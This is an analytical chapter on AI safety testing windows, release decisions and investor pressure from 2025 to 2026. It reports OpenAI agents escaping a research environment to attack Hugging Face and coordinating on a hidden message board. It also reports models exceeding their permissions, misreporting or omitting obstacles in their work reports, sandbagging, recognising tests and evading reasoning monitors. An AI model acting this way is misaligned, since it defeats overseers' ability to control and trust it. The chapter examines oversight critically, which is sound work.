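In July 2026, before OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were running on experimental OpenAI models and should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

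Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that closely monitoring agents' logs was the most basic part of the job, or "101 of agent monitoring".

A release gate could not have stopped this attack, because the agents did the damage during testing. For most products in earlier chapters, such as spacecraft software or a bank's computer system, a longer test makes the product safer and puts few outsiders at risk. But a longer test of a capable AI agent gives it more time to escape if the test environment is insecure. Developers therefore have to secure the environment before they extend the tests, which also takes time.

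*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what OpenAI did next. The company stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks in which they could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of task before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

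These burdens fell on research more than on products. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and had promised more safety testing. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

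Two years earlier, the rules in the GPT-4o system card barred OpenAI from even continuing to develop a model with a critical rating. The two ratings are not equivalent, because the 2024 rating took safeguards into account and the 2026 rating describes what the model can do. But the change shows that a developer can rewrite a voluntary release rule as well as enforce it.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours later OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It promised to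 resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The restart therefore depended on a condition instead of a date, although OpenAI itself would decide when it had met that condition.

### Withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra three days after the second pause. The company had planned to launch it in October, and it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, as Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

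Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly. The two faults are worse together, because a supervisor can correct an agent that exceeds its permissions if it reports this accurately, but a misleading report may hide the problem.

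Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Persistence would have been a selling point, so OpenAI could not simply remove it, even though it seems to have contributed to the bad results. Fixing a model's behaviour also usually takes more training, and OpenAI had just paused training on its latest models. That may be one reason it gave up on this version instead of trying to fix it by October.

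News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra or only delayed it. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, described a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

"Scrapped" fits because the next Astra that OpenAI released was GPT-6.2, on 17 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, does cover a 6.1 model, but it is a different one, GPT-6.1 Terra. "Delayed" is still a fair description of what customers experienced, since they got an improved Astra about two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for. OpenAI may also have reused some of its work on the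 abandoned version.

### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

It is hard to tell how far OpenAI had fixed the two faults by November, because the main safety findings in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra and not with GPT-6.1 Astra, the version that failed. The card did come out on the day of the launch, a clear improvement on the 87-day wait for GPT-4o's.

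GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, particularly during long tasks. That suggests an improvement over GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two such tests. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may have measured it differently. GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, had also declined, so OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals to compensate.

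OpenAI evidently does not block a release whenever one safety score gets worse. This is defensible because, with dozens of tests, some scores will fall by chance. But it makes "the bar" depend on judgements about how serious a decline is, and those judgements are easier to relax when a launch is close.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings weaken the evidence in its favour, since a model that recognises a test may behave better there than it does with customers. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, already considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned". He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he sees similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse. His argument is plausible, but it would be hard to prove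 using tests he considers unreliable.

### Who should decide

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI for taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, had raised a similar objection in the Washington Post's report on GPT-4o, saying there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their own policies.

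Both releases support this objection. OpenAI's leaders chose both GPT-4o's release date and how much testing time they would accept. The company's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra looks cautious, but no outside rule seems to have required it, so a different chief executive or a tighter budget could have led to a different result. An outside authority would not necessarily do better, since the drug studies suggest that regulators also hurry near deadlines.

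On 16 November, the day before the GPT-6.2 launch, California sued OpenAI. The state's Attorney General alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

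These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each case was. The complaint's introduction blames a general preference for speed rather than a particular launch date. If that claim is right, the pressure was more like the pressure to maintain the shuttle programme's flight rate than the pressure of a fixed deadline.

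OpenAI had addressed some of these points in August. It said it had long monitored its models, concentrating on the research and training it considered most dangerous, but conceded that the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. It considered the pause and the new safeguards evidence that it would slow down when risks required it. However, the complaint is mostly about what OpenAI did before the attack, which its later caution doesn't change.

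### Why one launch went ahead and the other did not

| | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence before the planned launch | Passing ratings from a hurried week of tests | Worse results than its predecessor in two tests |
| Likely cost of a delay | Launching after Google's event | Some lost sales and a weaker position against rivals |
| Outside pressure for caution | A voluntary promise to the White House | Public incidents and calls from lawmakers to slow down |

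The difference in evidence alone might explain both decisions. GPT-4o passed its tests, so OpenAI never had to choose between its launch date and a known danger. If the model had failed, the fallback plan suggests OpenAI would have launched the older version on the same day. GPT-6.1 Astra produced bad results that its managers could hardly ignore. NASA's decisions to postpone InSight and to launch Mars Polar Lander differed for much the same reason.

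The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch when its tests find a clear problem. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would postpone a model because testers had run out of time, since the company knew testers were short of time on GPT-4o and kept the date.

OpenAI also had unusually little to lose from a delay in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days before it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the withdrawal, so customers still had a new and very capable model to use. Replacing the failed model may not have taken long either. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the earlier model, described version 6.1 as something OpenAI could train largely within a week.

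The outside pressure is harder to weigh because some of it favored withdrawal and some favored release. OpenAI announced the withdrawal one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a new safety scandal would have been especially awkward. Lawmakers, technical experts and the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were calling for slower development, but Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the August pause had also left OpenAI and Anthropic on potentially different release timetables while both prepared to go public. OpenAI attributed its decision to the test results, and the timing does not contradict that, but the same results might have led to a different decision if there had been less outside pressure.

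The speed of AI releases makes it easier to abandon a single model. NASA had to wait 26 months after missing a Mars window, while OpenAI had another Astra ready in seven weeks. The same speed leaves less time to test each model and learn from it before the next is due.

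## How long outside testers get, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI ran its week of catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o internally. Developers also give outside evaluators access to some models before launch, and the length of that access is sometimes public. The published figures give a rough idea of whether outside evaluators have had less time as releases have sped up.

The most convenient collection is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and a person then spot-checked and corrected it. Readers who need certainty can check the original documents. The table below therefore uses other sources where possible, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a Financial Times report (2023) for GPT-4. Rows based only on miclchen's collection are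 less certain.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Group of experts | About six months | Financial Times |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 6 and 12 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access a week before launch | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the document | miclchen |
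| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access four weeks before launch | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks | 8 days | miclchen |
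| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

Testing time fell sharply after GPT-4 and has since varied between three days and about three weeks, without declining steadily. METR's windows grew during 2025, from a week with GPT-4.5 to three weeks with GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute's time fell from eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, six of them weekdays, to three working days with Opus 4.6. The two shortest windows in the table are from 2026, but ten entries from different testers and companies are weak evidence of a trend.

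The drop after GPT-4 is probably smaller than it looks, because outside experts did not necessarily spend the full six months testing that model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), one of them spent about ten hours testing it directly. A METR team working full time for a week could easily have put in more hours than that expert did.

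A long window still has some advantages over a short, intense one, because testers can think between sessions, try new tools and return to a changed model. Andrew White, a chemical engineer in the group that tested GPT-4, connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI prevented such results before the wider release.

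Outside testers can also get no time at all for reasons unrelated to a launch date. Kelly wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) that the UK AI Security Institute would reportedly not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times article citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, but dropped the request in October.

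### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

The UK AI Security Institute had three days with an early version of Opus 4.6. It tested only whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and it found no sabotage.

Opus 4.6 also appeared to be better than earlier models at recognising tests and less likely to say when it suspected one, which made that result less trustworthy. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The institute warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

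Apollo Research received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested, unlike in the institute's tests. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments to learn much more, and it expected this to take a significant amount of time. It decided to give no formal assessment, and in a joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic warned readers not to count Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

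Apollo's refusal was more useful than a hurried assessment would have been. Apollo could truthfully have said that it had found nothing extreme, but many readers would have taken that as approval. The refusal did not delay the launch. Nobody outside the two organisations knows whether that was because the date was fixed, or whether a few more weeks would have been enough for the new experiments.

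Anthropic had a similar problem with some of its own tests, including red-teaming by biology experts and trials in which people attempted difficult biology tasks with the model's help. Because these tests took longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Opus 4.6. It then compared the two versions' scores on automated tests and concluded that they had similar dangerous abilities. This check is sensible, but it can miss differences that the automated tests don't measure.

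One of the trials suggests that a test's length can change its result. Anthropic asked experts to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus and counted the critical errors. Fewer errors indicated a more dangerous model.

| Model | Time participants had | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

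Errors fall as the time allowed rises, even though this order puts Opus 4.6 before its predecessor. The models and participants also differed, so the table can't show that time was the cause. But Anthropic accepts that the trial conditions may explain some of the differences, and if they do, a shorter trial makes a model look safer than it is. An extra day probably wouldn't have changed the verdict on Opus 4.6, since Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8 errors.

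The system card's most direct evidence of hurry is that Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could have used that work to hide them. Anthropic judged this risk small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no sign of such aims. That reasoning is slightly circular, because some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped repair. Anthropic also warned that if schedules stay this tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

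### What testers told reporters

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the times as six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. It reports that people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the haste "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

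Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeats the newspaper's finding that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them unless a larger or better-equipped team had found them sooner.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives the same account, but all these articles summarise one newspaper report, so they aren't independent confirmation. The claim about o3 doesn't apply to every tester, since METR had two or three weeks with it. The newspaper seems to have compared some of OpenAI's shortest testing periods with the longest known one.

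Fifteen months later, the complaint had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers reported getting days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with capped usage, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. Costs had also risen. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder version of one hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

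Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary. Evaluators who want to see a company's next model have to "stay on their good side", he said. METR's report on GPT-5 is an example of this dependence. Because the report drew on sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it before publication. METR said that none of the other reports on its website were subject to this condition.

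The testers' accounts are better evidence that testing periods were short than of the reason, and neither article proves that fixed launch dates were the cause. Competition can make a company hurry even without a set date, and a developer might also limit access to protect its secrets or save computing power.

### What a short window rules out

Testers with only a few days mostly have to use tests they already have. That works poorly when a new model behaves in a new way, as Apollo found with Opus 4.6 and again seven months later with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo had three days with Astra, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. At the highest reasoning setting, the model showed awareness of being tested in about half the samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were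 not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Tests also have faults, and finding them takes time. OpenAI once gave versions of its models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without revealing that only one would. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some versions had inferred there was only one correct answer from a label in the test environment containing "single_true". Someone who looked only at the scores could have overestimated the models' ability. In some of the UK AI Security Institute's long tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, which testers would also need time to investigate.

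A hurried test can also underestimate a model's ability. Testers often have to build tools and instructions around a model to get its best performance, a process called elicitation. On one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its standard performance with an experimental set of tools. An evaluator without time to build such tools would have measured only the standard performance.

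Outside testers also need to check repairs. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, so it couldn't confirm the fix. OpenAI did run its own checks with outside red-teamers. Mars Polar Lander also went without a retest after its engineers corrected the wiring of the leg sensors.

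### The chance of finding a flaw

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a window might matter. Suppose a model has one hidden flaw, and testers have the same small chance of finding it at every moment they work. If they would need m working days on average, then

chance of finding the flaw within t days = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where e is a constant, about 2.718, and e^(−t/m) is the chance that they are still looking after t days. With an average of 40 days, they have a 12% chance of finding the flaw in five days and a 39% chance in 20 days, the period that Europe's code of practice treats as a minimum for most evaluations. They would need about 28 days for an even chance.

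Forty working days is roughly the two months that testers reportedly needed to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. One case can't establish an average, so other values are worth trying.

| Average time to find the flaw | Found in 3 days | Found in 5 days | Found in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 78% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 10 days | 26% | 39% | 86% |
| 40 days | 7% | 12% | 39% |
| 200 days | 1% | 2% | 10% |

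Testers will probably catch an obvious flaw in a few days and will usually miss a very obscure one even with 20 days, so extra weeks help most with flaws that fall between the two.

The formula assumes that testers are fully effective from the first day. If they spend three days getting their software to run, a five-day window leaves two days of testing, and the chance of finding the 40-day flaw falls from 12% to 5%. With a 20-day window, the same delay lowers the chance only from 39% to 35%. The formula also assumes that existing methods can reveal the flaw. If testers first need ten days to design a new test, they have no chance of finding the flaw in a five-day window. The formula does not cover flaws that the developer introduces after giving testers their copy.

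More testers can make up for a short window if they work separately and equally well. Four testers would cut the average from 40 days to 10, so in five days they would have the same 39% chance as one tester in 20 days. They would gain much less if they shared one connection with a usage cap.

Similarly, automation that made all the work ten times as fast would cut the average to four days and raise the five-day chance to 71%. But if half the work still depended on experts reading and thinking at their usual speed, the average would fall only to 22 days and the five-day chance would be about 20%. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them raises the average again.

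### Are longer windows necessary?

Companies also test their own models for flaws. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and ran about 2,400 simulated investigations on the model in an automated audit. Company staff also know more than outside testers about how the model works, and can keep testing after the outsiders' access ends. This makes short access for outsiders less worrying, but internal tests can be rushed too, as GPT-4o's were, and the company that runs them also decides whether to launch.

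Small updates don't need a month of outside tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for models whose abilities have jumped. That doesn't justify the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's critical level for hacking.

Part of OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times in 2025 was that automated tools had made testing more efficient. They surely have, but they save the most time on tests that are already too easy for strong models. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests that the tests could no longer rule out the next level of danger. Anthropic had to rely mainly on expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, which took longest.

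A better argument for short windows is that some serious problems are easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises. When the rules did not mention internet access, the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. Testers don't need weeks to find a flaw that appears in 12% of runs. Clearer rules reduced the number to two runs in 500. It was harder to tell whether Astra would have done the same in a real setting, because it often suspected that the exercise was simulated. The institute was still running experiments on that question when OpenAI published its results.

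The published windows may also be unrepresentative. miclchen points out that many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. The bias could go either way, since evaluators who were rushed have a reason to say so, and so do developers who gave testers plenty of time.

### Testing before a company uses its own model

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks that giving testers more time before public release would miss the main danger. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. In his view, a capable model with harmful aims would already cause damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training.

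The attack on Hugging Face the week before strongly supports Hobbhahn's argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. METR had raised a similar concern in its report on GPT-5 a year earlier. But his conclusion doesn't hold for every risk. Tests before launch still matter for chatbots that might harm vulnerable users or give criminals useful advice, because most of that damage happens after release.

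*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes the most specific proposal. Before using a new version of a model, a developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of that exact version. The developer could then use it only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The law might start the wait at ten days and later raise it to as many as 90, because some problems, such as those involving groups of agents or long tasks, take longer to appear. The auditor could allow an exception in an emergency.

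Training could continue during the wait because, annawang argues, blocking training as well as use would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. A fixed wait would also remove much of the reason to hurry the tests, since finishing early would not bring the model into use any sooner. But developers could still waste the time, and the rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because safety testing is the only use it allows from the first day.

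OpenAI adopted part of this idea after the attack. Before staff could use Astra models widely for coding, the models had to go through internal alignment tests and an initial period of restricted internal use, and they had to pass the tests. In September 2026 OpenAI also promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of giving outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

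## Investor milestones and stock market listings

Outside testers who get only a few days with a model rarely learn why. Financial pressure is one possible reason, since the leading AI developers spend more than they earn and some of their funding depends on meeting deadlines. There seems to be no public evidence that an investor's deadline or a stock market listing has shortened a safety test, but research on other industries suggests that financial targets can make companies less careful.

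### How money comes to depend on dates

Investors often give a fast-growing company part of their money at once and the rest later, sometimes only if the company has finished a product or reached a certain revenue by an agreed date. A company that borrows owes interest from the day it takes the loan, and one that leases a data centre usually owes rent from a fixed day, whether or not it has a model to run there. Before a share sale, managers also want strong recent revenue, because buyers use it to judge what the shares are worth.

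The cost of delay builds steadily under some of these arrangements and jumps at a deadline under others. Suppose a developer rents a data centre for $1.2 billion a year and postpones the model that was meant to pay for it. Every two weeks of extra testing cost about $46 million in rent. Now suppose an investor can withhold $10 billion if the company misses a 31 December deadline. Delay costs nothing up to that date, but a company that finishes on 2 January could lose the full amount. Managers then have little reason to hurry in the summer and a very strong one in the last week of the year. The FDA's review targets worked in a similar way, and approvals bunched just before them.

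Either arrangement threatens safety tests only if the tests can delay or prevent the payment. They can when the payment depends on launching a model or on what the model earns, but not when it depends on legal paperwork.

### SoftBank's year-end condition

In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and the rest by the end of the year. SoftBank would provide $30 billion of the total and other investors the remainder. In return, OpenAI had to change its legal structure, in which a non-profit controlled the business, by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank could cut its contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI missed that deadline.

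The deadline was somewhat flexible. SoftBank had told its shareholders that it was the end of the year "or early next year", according to The Information. SoftBank could also waive its right to pay less, and OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in time. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* gives 26 December 2025 as the date of the final payment, which raised SoftBank's stake to about 11%.

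Up to $10 billion from SoftBank depended on this deadline, but it put pressure on OpenAI's lawyers and negotiators rather than its safety testers, because launching a model sooner would not have met the condition. At most, OpenAI might have wanted to look successful while SoftBank still had a choice, and there is no evidence that this affected a release.

### Three companies go to the stock market

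In June 2026 three AI developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes his AI company xAI, was due to list on 11 June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it was moving towards a listing. OpenAI announced a week later that it had filed confidentially, which lets US regulators review a company's draft documents before the public sees them.

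Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October, and Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, thought trading could start before Thanksgiving. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. Trading did start before Thanksgiving, on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The listing was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026).

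OpenAI said in June that a listing might take a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It did not say what those things were. But Altman told staff the same week that he expected the company to list within a year, according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026).

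A listing date is fairly easy to move while it is still private. Moving it gets harder once the company has published its accounts and its bankers have begun marketing the shares to investors, but companies still postpone listings at that stage when markets fall. The more plausible danger to testing is that a company would want to release an impressive new model before investors decide what to pay for its shares. But it would also want to avoid a scandal in those weeks, which is a reason to test more.

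### The December 2025 "code red"

The best-documented case of outside pressure on an AI release date came from a competitor. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best software on many tests. About two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told staff to put off other projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. In his memo he promised a new reasoning model for the following week, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

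OpenAI's "code red" was less exceptional than the phrase suggests. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that it had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to focus on one goal.

Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but that pressure from competitors had brought the date forward to the 9th (quoted in Windows Central, *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, 2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that OpenAI's code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that she also denied that OpenAI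 had rushed the model, and that executives said it would be wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI might have moved the launch up in late November in response to Google's release, before Altman declared the code red, and it had certainly been building the model for longer than a few weeks. Warren's report relies on an unnamed source, but the date he gave was only two days off, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to deny being rushed. OpenAI probably launched earlier than planned, but by no more than about three weeks, since the original plan was also for December.

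It is harder to tell whether safety testing lost any of that time. Some business customers had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks before the launch, and one early tester reported access from 25 November, 16 days before launch. This shows the model already worked well before the code red, but these customers were mostly checking whether it was useful.

The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 and that executives overruled them. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model, points out that "some employees" could mean three people out of 25, and that they may have wanted a better product rather than a safer one. The reviewer saw no sign of recklessness but doubted that a company releasing a model every month could give each one proper attention.

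OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on launch day and covers a wide range of tests. The security company Irregular tested the model's hacking skills, and Apollo Research completed a full evaluation of whether the model would scheme. The card does not give the dates of any of these tests. Two months after the launch, Apollo felt unable to complete a full scheming evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6.

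OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5.2, without fully establishing why it was worse than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to faulty grading, but the rest looked like a real decline in how the model handled some requests for help with illegal activity. OpenAI left this for future updates. Another week might have been enough to find the cause, though companies also launch with known minor faults when they aren't rushed.

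In April 2026 OpenAI added tests of whether a monitor could detect bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. In some cases it appeared to OpenAI to give worse answers on purpose, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. It would have been better to know this before launch, but the deadline may not be why the tests came later, because the research paper describing them only appeared in December 2025.

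Shortening the tests of GPT-5.2 would probably have done less harm than shortening those of a more capable model, because GPT-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was already available, in OpenAI's tests of hacking and AI research.

Money may help explain why Altman took Gemini 3 so seriously. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Altman feared a less popular ChatGPT would not bring in enough cash to pay for $1.4 trillion of deals. Fortune also reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. These are good reasons to worry about a rival, but neither sum is known to have depended on launching GPT-5.2 by a certain date.

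### Coincidences in time

Anyone looking for a link between funding and releases will find plenty of dates that fall close together.

| Financial event | Nearby decision about a model | Known connection |
|---|---|---|
| Disney invests $1 billion in OpenAI, December 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 the same week | None |
| SoftBank makes its final payment, 26 December 2025 | OpenAI had launched GPT-5.2 15 days earlier | None, since the payment depended on the restructuring |
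| Anthropic discloses its listing plans, 1 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 the same month | None |
| OpenAI discloses its filing, 8 June 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-6.1 Astra in September | None, and the decision delayed a release |

BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* fairly summarized the news by putting the Disney deal and GPT-5.2 in one headline, but the pairing isn't evidence that one caused the other. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally a little over three months before it disclosed its listing plans. That timing also doesn't establish why Anthropic dropped the promise, though it might make a reader suspicious.

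A company that releases models often will almost inevitably launch some of them close to investor milestones. If it launches a model every 30 days, every date is within 15 days of a launch. We would therefore expect a gap like the one between GPT-5.2 and SoftBank's payment even if the two were unrelated.

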